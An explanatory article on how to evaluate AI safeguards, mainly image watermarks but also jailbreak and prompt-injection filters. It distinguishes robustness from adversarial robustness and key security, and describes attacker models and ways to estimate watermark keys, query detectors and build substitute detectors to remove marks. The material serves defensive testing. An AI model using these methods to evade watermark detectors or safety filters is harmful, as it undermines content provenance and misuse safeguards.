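# Random-perturbation robustness and adversarial security in evaluations of AI safeguards

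## Three properties that safeguard tests confuse

An AI safeguard is a technical measure that prevents or reveals misuse of an AI system. Examples include watermarks in generated images, models trained to refuse dangerous requests, filters that screen what users type, and defences that keep an AI assistant from obeying instructions planted in a web page. Evaluators test safeguards by disturbing them. Some disturbances, such as noise, compression, typing errors or a fixed list of old attack prompts, do not depend on how the safeguard works. Others come from an adversary who studies the safeguard and looks for whatever will defeat it. A safeguard can survive thousands of random disturbances and still fail against an adversary. Researchers on digital watermarking encountered this problem in the early 2000s, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

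An image watermark called Broken Arrows shows how far apart the two results can be. Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas built it for BOWS-2, an international contest in watermark breaking, and their paper *Broken Arrows* (2008) describes precautions for both robustness and security. Ordinary image processing barely troubles it. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, put Broken Arrows and two newer watermarks into 200 photographs and then applied basic edits to the pixel values, a family that includes JPEG compression, sharpening and gamma correction. Only JPEG at a quality setting of 5 defeated the detectors, and a picture saved that coarsely is hardly worth having. (They left out crops and rotations.)

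The contest had exposed a different weakness in its later rounds, when participants could collect many images marked with the same secret key and found flaws that the early rounds had not shown. Bas himself then worked on attacks, and *Two key estimation techniques for the broken arrows watermarking scheme* (Bas and Westfeld, 2009) presented two methods for estimating the key. A good estimate of the key threatens every current and future picture marked with it, whereas coarse JPEG compression spoils the mark only in the picture being compressed.

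### Watermarks, detectors and keys

A digital watermark is a faint signal that a program called the embedder adds to an image, a recording or a text. Another program, the detector, checks whether a file carries the signal. The two programs share a secret key, which determines what the signal looks like. *Digital Watermarking Security* explains that the key is needed because many schemes are standardised, and if the reference pattern were public, anyone could remove or mask it.

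Broken Arrows makes a good example because its detector has a simple geometry. The detector describes the image by its coarse and fine detail (a wavelet transform) and then uses the key to boil that description down to a short list of numbers $\mathbf r$, 128 of them in Gesny and Giboulot's version. Such a list is a direction in a 128-dimensional space. The key also fixes a secret direction $\mathbf k$, of length one, and the detector computes the angle $\theta$ between the two:

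$$\cos\theta = \frac{|\mathbf r^{T}\mathbf k|}{\lVert \mathbf r\rVert}$$

If the angle is small enough, the image lies inside a cone around $\mathbf k$ and the detector reports a watermark. Embedding the mark pushes the image into the cone, as far from the border as the limit on visible change allows.

An image that nobody marked can also land in the cone by chance. The share of innocent items that a detector wrongly flags is its false-alarm rate. When unmarked images point in all directions equally often, the rate for one cone of half-angle $\theta$ in $M$ dimensions is

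$$P_{FA} = 1 - I_{\cos^2\theta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{M-1}{2}\right)$$

where $I$, the regularised incomplete beta function, gives the share of directions that miss the cone. For $M = 128$, a rate of one in a million allows a half-angle of about 65 degrees. That sounds absurdly generous, but in so many dimensions almost every direction lies close to a right angle from $\mathbf k$. Broken Arrows actually uses 50 secret cones, which multiplies the false-alarm rate by at most 50, so each cone has to be somewhat narrower.

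Gesny and Giboulot set the false-positive rate at one in a million, the figure from BOWS-2. Some newer watermarks can reach far lower rates on untouched images, but they argue against competing on this, because a rate of one in a million that holds under every attack is better than one of $10^{-100}$ that holds under only a few edits. Whatever the rate, an evaluator has to fix it before comparing two watermarks, since a detector that flags images more readily also misses fewer damaged marks.

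Many watermarks also carry a message. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) describes a company that sells generated images and hides a customer number in each one. A decoder recovers the number with the right key, and should return random bits if the key is wrong or the image is unmarked. An adversary might want to erase the number, or to *spoof* it by planting another customer's number in an image that customer never ordered.

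### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Attacks on language models are usually text. A jailbreak is an input written to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by placing a forbidden request inside a story. A prompt injection normally comes from someone other than the user. The attacker puts instructions in an email, document or web page, and an AI assistant that reads the text for the user follows them as though the user had given them.

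Defences against both often include a detector, a program that decides whether a request or document is harmful. A detector also has a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. A detector that blocked every input would stop every attack but be useless.

The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the adversary reaches a stated goal. For watermark removal, it is the share of marked images that the detector no longer flags. For a jailbreak, it is the share of forbidden requests that get a real answer, and for a prompt injection, the share of tasks in which the assistant carries out the planted instruction. The rate means little without a description of the attacker. A 2 percent success rate for a list of last year's prompts would be weak evidence of how often someone with a week to experiment with the defence would succeed.

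### Kalker's two definitions

Doërr and Dugelay write in *Signal Coherent Watermarking in Video* that robustness and security were "mixed concepts for a very long time" in watermarking research. Later authors keep returning to Ton Kalker's definitions from 2001. Kalker defines robust watermarking as a way to create a communication channel inside the original content without noticeably degrading it. Damage to the marked content lowers the channel's capacity, but only as "a smooth function" of how severe the damage is. He defines security as "the inability by unauthorized users to have access to the raw watermarking channel".

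Capacity here is the number of message bits that the channel can carry reliably, and it must decline smoothly for a watermark to count as robust. Gesny and Giboulot measured capacity on 1,000 photographs. PixelSeal, a watermark from Meta, carried about 240 bits in an unedited image, 237 after JPEG compression at quality 80 and 224 at quality 50. Cropping also reduced its capacity gradually, from 228 bits at the 80 percent crop to 216 at 70 percent and 192 at 60 percent. Adobe's TrustMark carried 54 bits at the 80 percent crop and fewer than 2 at 70 percent. On Kalker's definition, PixelSeal is robust to cropping over this range and TrustMark isn't. A test that stopped at the 80 percent crop would have missed TrustMark's sharp drop.

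The word "raw" is essential to the definition of security. Access means removing, detecting, estimating, writing or modifying the hidden bits, and Kalker adds that their meaning doesn't matter. Somebody who can rewrite the bits has therefore broken security, even without knowing what they stand for. Conversely, some attacks on a watermarking *application* don't require access to the channel. In the deadlock attack, a person adds a second watermark to a picture that already has one, so that two people can claim to own it. Both detectors work correctly, but finding a mark no longer shows who owns the picture. *Watermarking Security Part One* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) excludes this attack from its theory for that reason.

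### Why intent does not draw the line

Doërr and Dugelay come close to saying that robustness is about accidents and security is about attacks. In their account, robustness concerns regular customers, whose blind processing may damage the watermark, while security concerns malicious customers, who try to learn something about the system.

Cayre and colleagues object that intent alone can't separate robustness from security. A website might compress an image to save bandwidth, and someone else might compress the same image at the same setting to remove its watermark. The resulting files are identical, so the detector gives the same result for both. Cayre and colleagues therefore assign all classical processing (compression, filtering, added noise, geometric changes) to robustness, whatever the motive. Security covers only the remaining deliberate attacks, which may aim to read or write hidden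 messages as well as remove them.

This rule relies on a list of classical operations, which will go out of date. An adversary can now run an image through a generative model that redraws it almost unchanged but removes the watermark. It is unclear whether this counts as classical processing. In their comparison with Broken Arrows, Gesny and Giboulot group it with JPEG compression because the person doing it has no access to the detector and gets no feedback. They sort attacks by what the attacker can find out, which seems more reliable than sorting them by type of edit.

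Comesaña Alfaro (2006), in the University of Vigo doctoral thesis *Side-Informed Data Hiding*, summarises a distinction that he and two colleagues proposed in 2005. An adversary attacks robustness by trying to raise the probability of error in the hidden channel, and attacks security by trying to gain knowledge about the key. The adversary may well use that knowledge to cause errors later, in which case the attack on security was preparation for an attack on robustness. The proposal also assumes Kerckhoffs's principle, that the adversary knows everything about the system except the key.

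Attacks on security are always deliberate, because nobody estimates a secret key by accident, while attacks on robustness may or may not be. The boundary between the two therefore addresses Comesaña Alfaro's complaint that Kalker's definitions leave out intent, without using intent to classify attacks. It also lets one calculate security as the amount of information about the key that marked images leak. Cayre and colleagues arrive at a related quantity, the number of marked images that an adversary needs to estimate the key.

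One family of attacks is hard to classify as a matter of either robustness or security. In a sensitivity attack, or oracle attack, the adversary has a working detector and repeatedly submits altered images to observe its outputs. Cayre and colleagues describe this as a way of estimating the key, which would make it a matter of security. Comesaña Alfaro presents a new sensitivity attack in the chapter on robustness, but measures what a detector's outputs reveal about the key in the chapter on security. Both placements are reasonable, because repeated queries can reveal the key, or they can find a small change that flips the decision on one image while revealing little about the key.

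### Adversarial robustness as a third property

Neural networks have made that second use of queries much more important. Since 2018 most new image watermarks have used an embedder network and a decoder network that developers train together to withstand a fixed set of edits. Such networks are prone to adversarial examples, which are small input changes that an attacker designs, after studying or probing the network, to change its output sharply. The attacker doesn't need a key to find these changes, and many of these watermarks don't have one.

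In their September 2026 paper on the watermarking channel, Gesny and Giboulot propose treating this as a separate property. They divide reading a watermark into two steps. A network first turns the image into a list of numbers, and a rule that depends on the key then extracts the message from the list. Key security, which they call "watermarking security", concerns the rule and depends on whether someone who collects marked images can learn enough about the key to forge marks more often than chance would allow. Adversarial robustness concerns the network and depends on how much an adversary has to alter an image to get the output they want.

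They base the distinction on what the adversary gains. Someone who has estimated the key can write any message into any image, whereas an adversarial example is a single alteration with one effect, such as erasing a mark, and it may not work on another image or against another system.

According to the September paper, current papers confuse the two when they discuss either. The TrustMark paper mentions neither. The September paper describes Google DeepMind's report on its SynthID-Image watermark as the only known paper on a system of this type that specifically discusses watermarking security, but one that mixes forgery, removal and the extraction of secrets with adversarial robustness and the copying of models. The same team's Broken Arrows comparison, published only months earlier, also confuses the two. Under the heading "Security", it covers four scenarios in which an attacker tries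 to erase the mark from individual images, but the September paper classifies that study as adversarial machine learning.

The same paper has evidence in both directions on whether a watermark can have one of these properties without the others in practice. One way to gauge a network's exposure to adversarial examples is its Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input. To shift the output by a distance $d$, an adversary must alter the image by at least $d/L$. Broken Arrows uses a transform that preserves distances, so its constant is 1. The estimate for PixelSeal's network, averaged over 100 images, was 1,079. A large constant does not prove that a tiny harmful change exists, but the bound no longer rules one out. Broken Arrows does very well by this measure, but it is also the watermark whose key Bas and Westfeld set out to estimate.

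The opposite case is SNW, a watermark that Gesny and Giboulot designed themselves. According to their analysis, an adversary cannot find the key with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the directions in which data vary most, however many marked images they collect. This guarantee covers only one method of estimating the key, though an important one, and it did not protect the mark from removal. WmForger, an attack that does not use the detector, cut SNW's capacity from 685 bits to 107 in 100 steps. The same attack cut PixelSeal's capacity from 240 bits to 72, so SNW still kept more, but the secrecy of its key had no bearing on the loss.

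Gesny and Giboulot quote Kalker's 2001 definition to support their narrower idea of security, but taken literally, it covers both properties. The first forbidden act on Kalker's list is removal, and an adversarial example can remove a mark. The better argument for separating the properties is practical. If a key leaks, its owner can issue a new one or move to a scheme that leaks less, but a network that small changes can mislead will be just as easy to mislead under the new key.

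| Property | What varies from test to test | What the adversary learns | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The type and strength of disturbances that ignore how the safeguard works | Nothing | How well the safeguard still works: detection rate, capacity, share of inputs handled correctly |
| Adversarial robustness | The adversary's access to the safeguard and the effort allowed | How the safeguard works or responds | Attack success rate, and the size of the change that the attack needs |
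| Key security | The number and kind of marked items that the adversary collects | Part or all of the key | How many items it takes to estimate the key well enough |

From here on, the three names have these meanings, and *adversarial security* covers both adversarial robustness and key security. In watermarking papers, "security" alone usually means key security, but the two Gesny and Giboulot papers show that the meaning is worth checking.

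Most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections have no key in this sense, so for them adversarial security is the same as adversarial robustness. Under the table's classification, a very common test of these defences, the fixed list of known jailbreak prompts, measures robustness. Each prompt may once have been a clever attack on some model, but nobody chose it with the present defence in mind.

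## Deciding what the adversary knows and can observe

Before testing adversarial security, the evaluator has to decide how much the adversary knows about the safeguard, what they can collect, and whether they can experiment on the detector. All of the test's results depend on these choices.

How well a defence performs can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Forgotten Siblings*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) tested one defence against three attacks that try to copy a machine-learning model by sending it queries. The model was a decision tree, which sorts each case by a series of simple comparisons until it reaches an end point with an answer. The defence counts queries close to the borders between answers, where a copier has to probe, and blocks a user who sends too many. On data about wine quality, it stopped a standard attack after the attacker had copied 11 percent of the end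 points. An attacker who hid each probing query among 40 random ones got no further. But an attacker who took the decoys from a leaked half of the training data copied the whole tree.

*Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, recommends starting from the deployment to decide what the adversary knows and can observe. Its main case is the forensic watermark that film studios use to trace individual copies, and it specifies what the adversary can obtain in each scenario. This approach is sensible because the deployment often leaves the evaluator no choice about what access to assume.

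### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that nobody can realistically keep an encryption algorithm secret for years, so his principle counts only the key as secret. Cayre and colleagues apply the principle to watermarking. They add that nobody should rely on hiding a design because the protection it gives "cannot be measured by any means", which matters more to an evaluator than the difficulty of keeping the secret.

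A toy scheme from their paper helps to explain how a key differs from a hidden design. The embedder turns a picture into a string of bits and overwrites some of them with the hidden message. The key is the list of positions, in order, where the message bits go. With 8 bits and a 4-bit message there are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 possible keys, so an adversary who has seen no pictures yet has one chance in 1,680 of guessing correctly. A real scheme would use far longer strings, but the calculation is the same, and one can also calculate how the uncertainty shrinks as the adversary sees more pictures. Nobody can do this for a hidden design, because there is no list of all the schemes an engineer might have chosen, and a single employee could quickly end the uncertainty by revealing the design.

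Under this principle, the person assessing the system plays the part of a pirate who has obtained the algorithm, though the company need not publish it. Such a pirate can run every step of the detector that doesn't involve the key, and so can turn each marked picture into the same list of numbers the detector works with. Keeping the choice of method secret would give little protection anyway, since Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, trained a classifier that recognised which of eight watermarking methods had marked an image, from the image alone, with an accuracy of 0.878 to 0.953 across two image sets.

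The evaluator also has to define the key. In spread-spectrum watermarking, a classic family of methods, the embedder adds faint secret patterns to the content, and a random-number generator produces those patterns from a short seed. Cayre and colleagues define the key as the patterns, though many people would call the seed the key. Their reason is that someone who has the patterns can use the hidden channel without the seed. An evaluator who measured only how hard it is to recover the seed would miss attacks that recover the patterns directly.

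Gesny and Giboulot describe a specific threat in their September 2026 paper. A company hides a customer number in each image, and a malicious employee gives an outsider, Eve, the entire watermarking pipeline except the key. Eve collects marked images requested by independent customers and wants to spoof the number of one of them, Camille. The images reach her undamaged, and at least one is Camille's, but Eve does not know in advance what message it carries. Gesny and Giboulot state these assumptions explicitly, so readers can dispute each one.

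Many neural watermarks have no secret key and so, according to Gesny and Giboulot, no key security. An adversary can run the embedder on any images and messages they choose, so they don't need to collect images that others have watermarked.

### What the adversary collects

Cayre and colleagues took from Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the pioneers of public-key cryptography, the practice of sorting attacks by the data that the adversary sees. They study three settings, in each of which the same key has marked all the items:

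- **Marked content only.** The adversary has a collection of marked items and nothing else. The original name is the *watermarked only attack*.
- **Marked content with its hidden message.** The adversary also knows what each item carries, such as the name of a picture's author or the copy-protection status of a film. This is the *known message attack*.
- **Marked content with its original.** The adversary has each item both with and without the mark. This is the *known original attack*.

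In the toy scheme, the outcome depends on whether the adversary knows the messages. If it has only marked strings and the messages vary at random, it cannot tell the overwritten bits from the others, however many strings it collects. If it also has the messages, it can compare the first bit of each message with the corresponding marked string and rule out every position where the two ever differ. With enough strings, only one position remains. Repeating this for each message bit gives the whole key, which lets the adversary read, erase and write messages.

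An adversary who has the originals instead of the messages can compare each string before and after marking. Any position that changed must belong to the key. With enough pairs, the adversary learns all the positions but not their order, and so can erase a message but cannot read one or write a proper new one. An adversary who wants to forge is therefore better off here with the messages than with the originals, so the three settings have no simple order from weak to strong.

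The labels also don't specify whether the messages vary, and in this example the marked-content-only setting is safe only when they do. A seller might hide one buyer's serial number in every segment of a video. The overwritten positions would then hold the same values in every segment while the rest changed, so the adversary could find them. An evaluator should record how the messages vary as well as whether the adversary knows them.

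The adversary in this setting already has the original, so they don't need to remove the watermark from that item. They want the key so they can attack other items, for which no clean copy is available. Cayre and colleagues mention films on DVD, which studios marked for copy protection, though they had also sold older films in unmarked versions. A pirate could compare the versions of an old film and use what they learned on a new one.

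For AI-generated images, how easily an adversary can get such pairs depends on the deployment. Google DeepMind's *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a watermark that an embedder adds after the image is generated, so every marked image has an unmarked original, at least briefly. If the company does all the marking internally, it can keep the originals private. If it sells marking as a service, its customers have both versions. If it releases the embedder, anyone can make pairs. *SynthID-Image* says that access to pairs "significantly simplifies attacks", especially on systems that add the watermark after generation.

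Cayre and colleagues list further settings that they did not analyse. The adversary may have a poorer copy of the original, such as a thumbnail or a film trailer, or may estimate the original by removing noise from the marked version. Several buyers may also pool their copies of the same film, each carrying a different message. Google DeepMind faces a version of this last problem because a user can ask a generator for the same picture twice. It recommends that the same prompt and random seed should ideally give exactly the same marked image, so that the user has no differences to study.

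### Access to the detector

An adversary may be able to submit items as well as collect them. The least informative kind of access returns only a yes or no, such as whether an image carries a watermark or whether a filter blocks a request. That is enough for a sensitivity attack. A score reveals more, because the adversary can tell whether a change helped even when the yes-or-no answer stays the same. An adversary with full internals, meaning the detector's code and parameters, can compute which change to each pixel would lower the score fastest, without trial and error.

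NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses three common names in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to describe what the adversary knows. In a *white-box* attack, the adversary has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the adversary has little or no such knowledge, but may be able to send queries and receive labels or confidence scores. Everything between the two is *gray-box*. These names are handy but rather coarse, so it is safer to write out what the adversary knows and can observe. "Black-box" covers both an adversary who sees only a yes or no and one who sees a precise score, and "gray-box" might mean that the adversary knows the architecture without the parameters, or has both without the training data.

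The description of the adversary should also include the number of queries it can make. Cayre and colleagues report that an adversary can estimate the key of a basic spread-spectrum watermark with about as many detector queries as there are values carrying the mark. Known asymmetric schemes, in which the detector does not use the embedder's key, require about the square of that number. If 10,000 values carry the mark, the attack takes about 10,000 queries against the basic scheme and about 100 million against an asymmetric one. Yes-or-no access to the detector might therefore be enough to break the basic scheme but harmless to an asymmetric one.

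Whose computer the detector runs on also matters. A provider that answers the queries itself can look for suspicious sequences, as in the decision-tree experiment, and slow down or block the sender. Quiring and colleagues point out that this only works while the detector is outside the attacker's control. If the detector runs on the attacker's own laptop, the provider can't monitor the queries.

An evaluator can hardly assume that the adversary has no detector for generated content in the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code for meeting the AI Act's transparency duties, which apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Freshfields explains that providers under the final code must make a detection tool available, in principle free of charge, with a carve-out for some services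 that have fewer than a million monthly users. Providers must host the tools in the EU or make them suitable for running locally. According to the law firm PLMJ, only specialists will have access to the less reliable tools, such as watermark detection in free-form text. For most large image generators, though, it seems right to start by assuming that everyone can get a yes-or-no result from the detector.

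Answering queries is still very different from publishing the detector. In their comparison with Broken Arrows, Gesny and Giboulot argue that publication fully compromises a neural watermark, because the detector has no key and its network is vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also test watermarks in four scenarios, in which the adversary's knowledge ranges from full to none.

### How far a watermark detector resembles a classifier

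Much of this applies to AI safeguards in general, and Quiring and colleagues set out the reason in mathematical form. Take a classifier $f$, such as a spam filter, that gives each input $x$ one of two labels. Someone who wants to evade it looks for the smallest change $t$ that produces the desired label $y^*$:

$$\arg\min_t\; d(t) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+t) = y^*$$

Here $d(t)$ measures the size of the change. A watermark detector $g$ also gives one of two labels. Someone who wants to remove the mark from a marked image $\tilde{x}$ has to solve

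$$\arg\min_t\; d(t) \quad \text{such that} \quad g(\tilde{x}+t) = y^-$$

where $y^-$ means "no watermark". Apart from the names of the symbols, it's the same problem. Each function divides the space of possible inputs into two regions, and the adversary is looking for the shortest way across the border. Search methods can therefore move from one field to the other. Quiring and colleagues observe that a sensitivity attack from watermarking works directly on classifiers, and that a method for evading classifiers by genetic programming could serve against watermarks.

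They draw a second parallel between *model extraction* and *watermark estimation*. In model extraction, the adversary sends queries in order to build a copy $\hat f$ that behaves like the original:

$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} d\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big) \rightarrow 0$$

In this formula, $d$ is 0 when the copy and the original agree about an input and 1 when they differ, so the left-hand side is the share of inputs in the sample $U$ that the copy gets wrong. Replacing $f$ with $g$ gives watermark estimation, which corresponds to a failure of key security, whereas evasion corresponds to a failure of adversarial robustness.

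To test this, they trained a neural network to imitate the Broken Arrows detector, using 40,000 small greyscale images, half of them marked with a single key. They assumed that the attacker knew which part of the image detail held the mark but nothing else about how the scheme worked. They then used the imitation to alter 250 marked images from a different collection, checking the results with yes-or-no queries to the real detector. The real detector missed the mark in all 250, and the damage to the images was comparable to that caused by contestants' attacks in BOWS-2. An adversary without access to a detector's internals may therefore be able to build a usable substitute for it.

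The comparison between classifiers and watermark detectors has limits. Training places a classifier's border wherever it best separates the examples. A watermark designer chooses the border around a key and can give it almost any shape that still lets the detector find the mark, even a fractal one that is hard for an attacker to trace. A defence that relies on this freedom may be of no use to a classifier. Quiring and colleagues also note that some attacks exist only on one side. Averaging many marked images to expose the pattern they share has no equivalent in machine learning. The answers of a refusal-trained model, for example, do not all contain a faint pattern added with a secret key, so the three observation settings should not be stretched too far.

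They go further and say that the white-box setting does not carry over to watermarking, because an adversary who knows the original image or the watermark "has already succeeded". This is true for that one image but not for a key that marks thousands of images. Their own experiment is a counterexample, since the attacker learned from marked images and their unmarked counterparts, then removed the mark from different images.

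For an evaluator, the biggest difference from cryptography is the lack of a key. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the adversary knows everything except the key, so if a filter or a refusal-trained model has no key, the principle calls for a white-box test. The owner also can't recover from a leak by changing the key. Retraining the classifier may not help much, since an input that misleads a copy will probably mislead the original, and might mislead the retrained version for the same reason.

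### Is full knowledge too much to assume?

Many people who build or test safeguards think it is enough, for everyday purposes, to assume an adversary with limited access. NIST says that white-box attacks rest on "very strong assumptions" and calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use only a system's normal interfaces. Google DeepMind found it sufficient to enforce robustness against adversaries with limited information and computing power. Its main goal for SynthID-Image is to make black-box attacks require too many resources to carry out at scale, which it considers more achievable than resisting a determined white-box adversary. An evaluator who tested only with full access to the internals might fail a watermark over a weakness that no outsider could exploit.

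*MetaSeal* (2025) takes a middle position. Its attacker knows how the embedding and detection work and has some marked samples, but lacks the networks' internal parameters. The paper justifies this on the grounds that developers typically publish their algorithms but run the trained networks as closed cloud services. This is a fair description of common practice, but it means the parameters must be kept secret like a cryptographic key, and they are poorly suited to that role because engineers need access to them and they are hard to replace. *SynthID-Image* explains that a provider can easily update its detector but not its embedder, because images marked by the old embedder remain in circulation and the provider must still recognise them. It also warns that releasing one model openly can help people attack private models of the same family.

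The case for assuming full knowledge rests largely on how long the watermark's design would have to stay secret. Images marked this year will still be in circulation after the engineers who designed the watermark have moved to other jobs, and designs leak. Gesny and Giboulot's malicious colleague is a plausible adversary, and one such person is enough to expose the design.

Another reason to assume full knowledge is that a safeguard that withstands a fully informed adversary should also withstand the same adversary with less knowledge. Passing a test against a weak adversary doesn't show that it would withstand a strong one. NIST gives this as the main reason for white-box analysis, and Google DeepMind follows the same reasoning by preparing SynthID-Image for stronger attacks than it expects in deployment. But withstanding a particular white-box attack doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will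 withstand every adversary with less knowledge. Some defences hide the gradient, the information about which small changes matter most. An attack that depends on the gradient may then fail in a white-box test, even though an adversary who built a substitute model could get through.

On balance, every test should assume that the adversary knows the system's design, because the benefit of hiding it can't be measured. Whether to assume knowledge of a network's parameters is more debatable. If the developer has published them, the adversary can obtain them. If the developer keeps them private, a test against an adversary without them is still useful, provided the report explains why they are expected to stay private and includes a second result for an adversary who has them. NIST includes adaptive attacks, in which the adversary knows about the defences in place, in the white-box setting, and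 researchers now run such tests on language-model defences.

For each watermarking setting, the table gives the closest counterpart for a filter or a refusal-trained model. These are analogies, and they are loosest in the three rows about collected items.

| What the adversary of a watermark has | Nearest counterpart for a filter or refusal-trained model (analogy) | Where the analogy is weak |
|---|---|---|
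| The full design, but not the key | The architecture, training method and written rules, but not the parameters | Parameters are harder to replace than a key |
| Marked content only | A collection of answers that got past the safeguard | The answers carry no pattern that depends on a key |
| Marked content with its hidden message | Past requests, with the safeguard's decision on each | The decision depends on the request, while a hidden message can be anything |
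| Marked content with its original | Answers to the same requests from the model with and without the safeguard | The comparison shows what the safeguard changes, and there is no key for it to reveal |
| Yes-or-no answers from the detector | Trial requests that the safeguard blocks, refuses or lets through | A model can refuse in part, or answer uselessly |
| Scores from the detector | The filter's harm score, or the model's probabilities for its next words | Word probabilities are only an indirect measure of how close a model is to refusing |
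| The detector's full internals | The parameters of the filter or model | A watermark may still have a secret key, while the filter or model usually has no secret left |

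## Testing against random and routine perturbations

To test robustness, an evaluator watermarks a set of images, fixes a rule for when an image counts as marked, damages the images in ways chosen beforehand, and counts how many the detector still recognises. The evaluator does not search for the damage that would hurt the watermark most. The test is easy to run, but its result depends heavily on the decision rule and the types of damage chosen.

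### Fixing the decision rule

A watermark detector's decision rule determines its false-alarm rate. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) benchmarked watermarks that could help a platform trace a picture's origin after uploading has stripped its metadata. They ran the detectors of four TrustMark variants on 85 unmarked photographs, each in four versions: untouched, compressed, shrunk and cropped. Depending on the variant, the detector falsely reported a watermark in at least one version of 5.9 to 15.3 percent of the photographs. This happens because TrustMark's error correction replaces a damaged message with a similar valid one, and a random 100-bit string is sometimes close enough to a valid message to be corrected into it.

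The same watermark does far better under a different rule. Suppose the verifier already knows which message to expect, and accepts the image only if at least $k$ of the $n$ bits match. If the bits read from an unmarked image behave like fair coin tosses, the chance of a false match is

$$P_{FM}(k,n) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} 2^{-n}$$

Requiring 74 of the 100 bits to match keeps the false-match probability below one in a million, and none of the unmarked photographs produced a false match. A robustness figure for TrustMark therefore means little unless the evaluator states which matching rule was used.

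*SynthID-Image* reports that the coin-toss assumption usually fails for the bits from real detectors, so Google DeepMind counts false alarms on unmarked images instead. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that their counts of matching bits were consistent with the assumption, but they acknowledge that this can't prove it. Counting is safer where it is feasible. But in 10,000 unmarked images, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces about ten false alarms, while a rate of one in a million will probably produce none, so estimating very low rates requires some theory.

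Google DeepMind also uses a single threshold for every kind of damage. A deployed detector has no information about whether a picture was cropped or compressed, so it can't adjust its threshold to match. A test that recalibrates the detector for each kind of damage will make the watermark look more robust than it will be in use.

### Choosing the damage and what to count

*SynthID-Image* lists 30 transformations in six groups: colour changes, noise, overlays such as text and logos, loss of quality, spatial changes such as crops and rotations, and combinations. The team chose edits that are easy to make on a phone or in a social media app and that keep the picture's meaning and a reasonable level of quality. They applied them to 10,000 photographs, once at random strengths and once at the most severe setting, with the false-alarm rate averaging 0.1 percent across the severe versions.

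When the edits were applied at random strengths, the detector for TrustMark-Q, one of the four variants, found the mark in 100 percent of the noisy images but only about 41 percent of the spatially altered ones. Its average over the whole list was about 79 percent, which doesn't reflect its performance in either case. SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark that partners can use, averaged 99.98 percent. However, Google DeepMind picked and tuned the list while developing its watermark, and a developer that has spent years training against common edits should do well on such a list.

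*SynthID-Image* uses "worst" to mean the strongest setting of each listed edit, whereas an adversary's worst case is the most harmful change they can find, listed or not. The strongest setting also isn't always the hardest for a watermark to survive. WAM, a watermark from Meta, was detected in 81.3 percent of images after colour changes of random strength and 84.0 percent after the most severe ones. The paper also notes that neural networks may perform worse on a small rotation than on a quarter turn. It is therefore better to test a range of strengths than only the strongest.

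The evaluator must also decide what counts as a watermark surviving. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested PixelSeal at slightly reduced strength by compressing watermarked images to JPEG quality 75. On average, 98.8 percent of the bits survived, and every image passed the expected-message test, but all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8 percent of the images. Because PixelSeal has no error correction, this setting would work for checking whether a known message is present, but not for reliably reading an unknown customer number.

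### Treating damage as noise

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, use an older idea from watermarking to measure different kinds of damage on one scale. Any change to the pixels disturbs the numbers from which the detector reads the message, and they model this disturbance as random noise. In September they applied the idea to watermarks that a network adds after the image is generated, including TrustMark.

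In this model, the embedder writes each bit as $+\varrho$ or $-\varrho$. Damage adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the detector looks only at the sign of the result. A bit flips when the noise is large enough to change the sign, which happens with probability

$$p = \Phi(-\varrho/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The capacity, in reliable message bits per embedded bit, is then

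$$C = 1 - h_2(p), \qquad h_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The binary entropy $h_2$ measures how uncertain the detector should be about each bit. If no bits flip, the entropy is 0 and the capacity is 1. If half of them flip, the detector can do no better than guess, and the capacity is 0.

For TrustMark, the September paper reports the following ratios and capacities from 10,000 images. The flip probabilities follow from the ratios.

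| Change to the image | Signal-to-noise ratio $\varrho/\sigma$ | Flip probability $p$ | Capacity from the formula | Measured capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 2.67 | 0.4% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Contrast doubled | 1.26 | 10% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Crop to 60 percent | 0.26 | 40% | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Quarter turn | 0.20 | 42% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

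A misprint in the September paper drops the "1 minus" from its general formula, which would give the untouched image a capacity of about 0.01 and the cropped one 0.97. With the "1 minus" restored, as in the May paper, the formula reproduces all five of TrustMark's entries. One entry for VideoSeal, another Meta watermark, still doesn't fit. The September paper gives a ratio of 1.17 and a capacity of 0.74 for a quarter turn, but 1.17 yields about 0.47. A ratio of 1.71 would yield 0.74, so the last two digits were probably swapped.

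How robust TrustMark appears depends on which perturbations in the table the evaluator tests. TrustMark loses almost no capacity under compression alone, but doubling the contrast removes nearly half of it, and cropping to 60 percent leaves practically none. People routinely make all three changes to pictures. Averaging over the perturbations doesn't solve the problem, because adding more compression settings would raise the average without any change to the watermark. Gesny and Giboulot's own comparison of TrustMark with Broken Arrows left out crops and rotations, so it could not have exposed TrustMark's weakness to cropping.

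The strengths of the edit and the watermark also matter. TrustMark still works at an 80 percent crop but fails at 70 percent. When Gesny and Giboulot used different photographs and set all the watermarks to the same faint level for a fairer comparison, TrustMark's capacity was only 0.61 before any edits.

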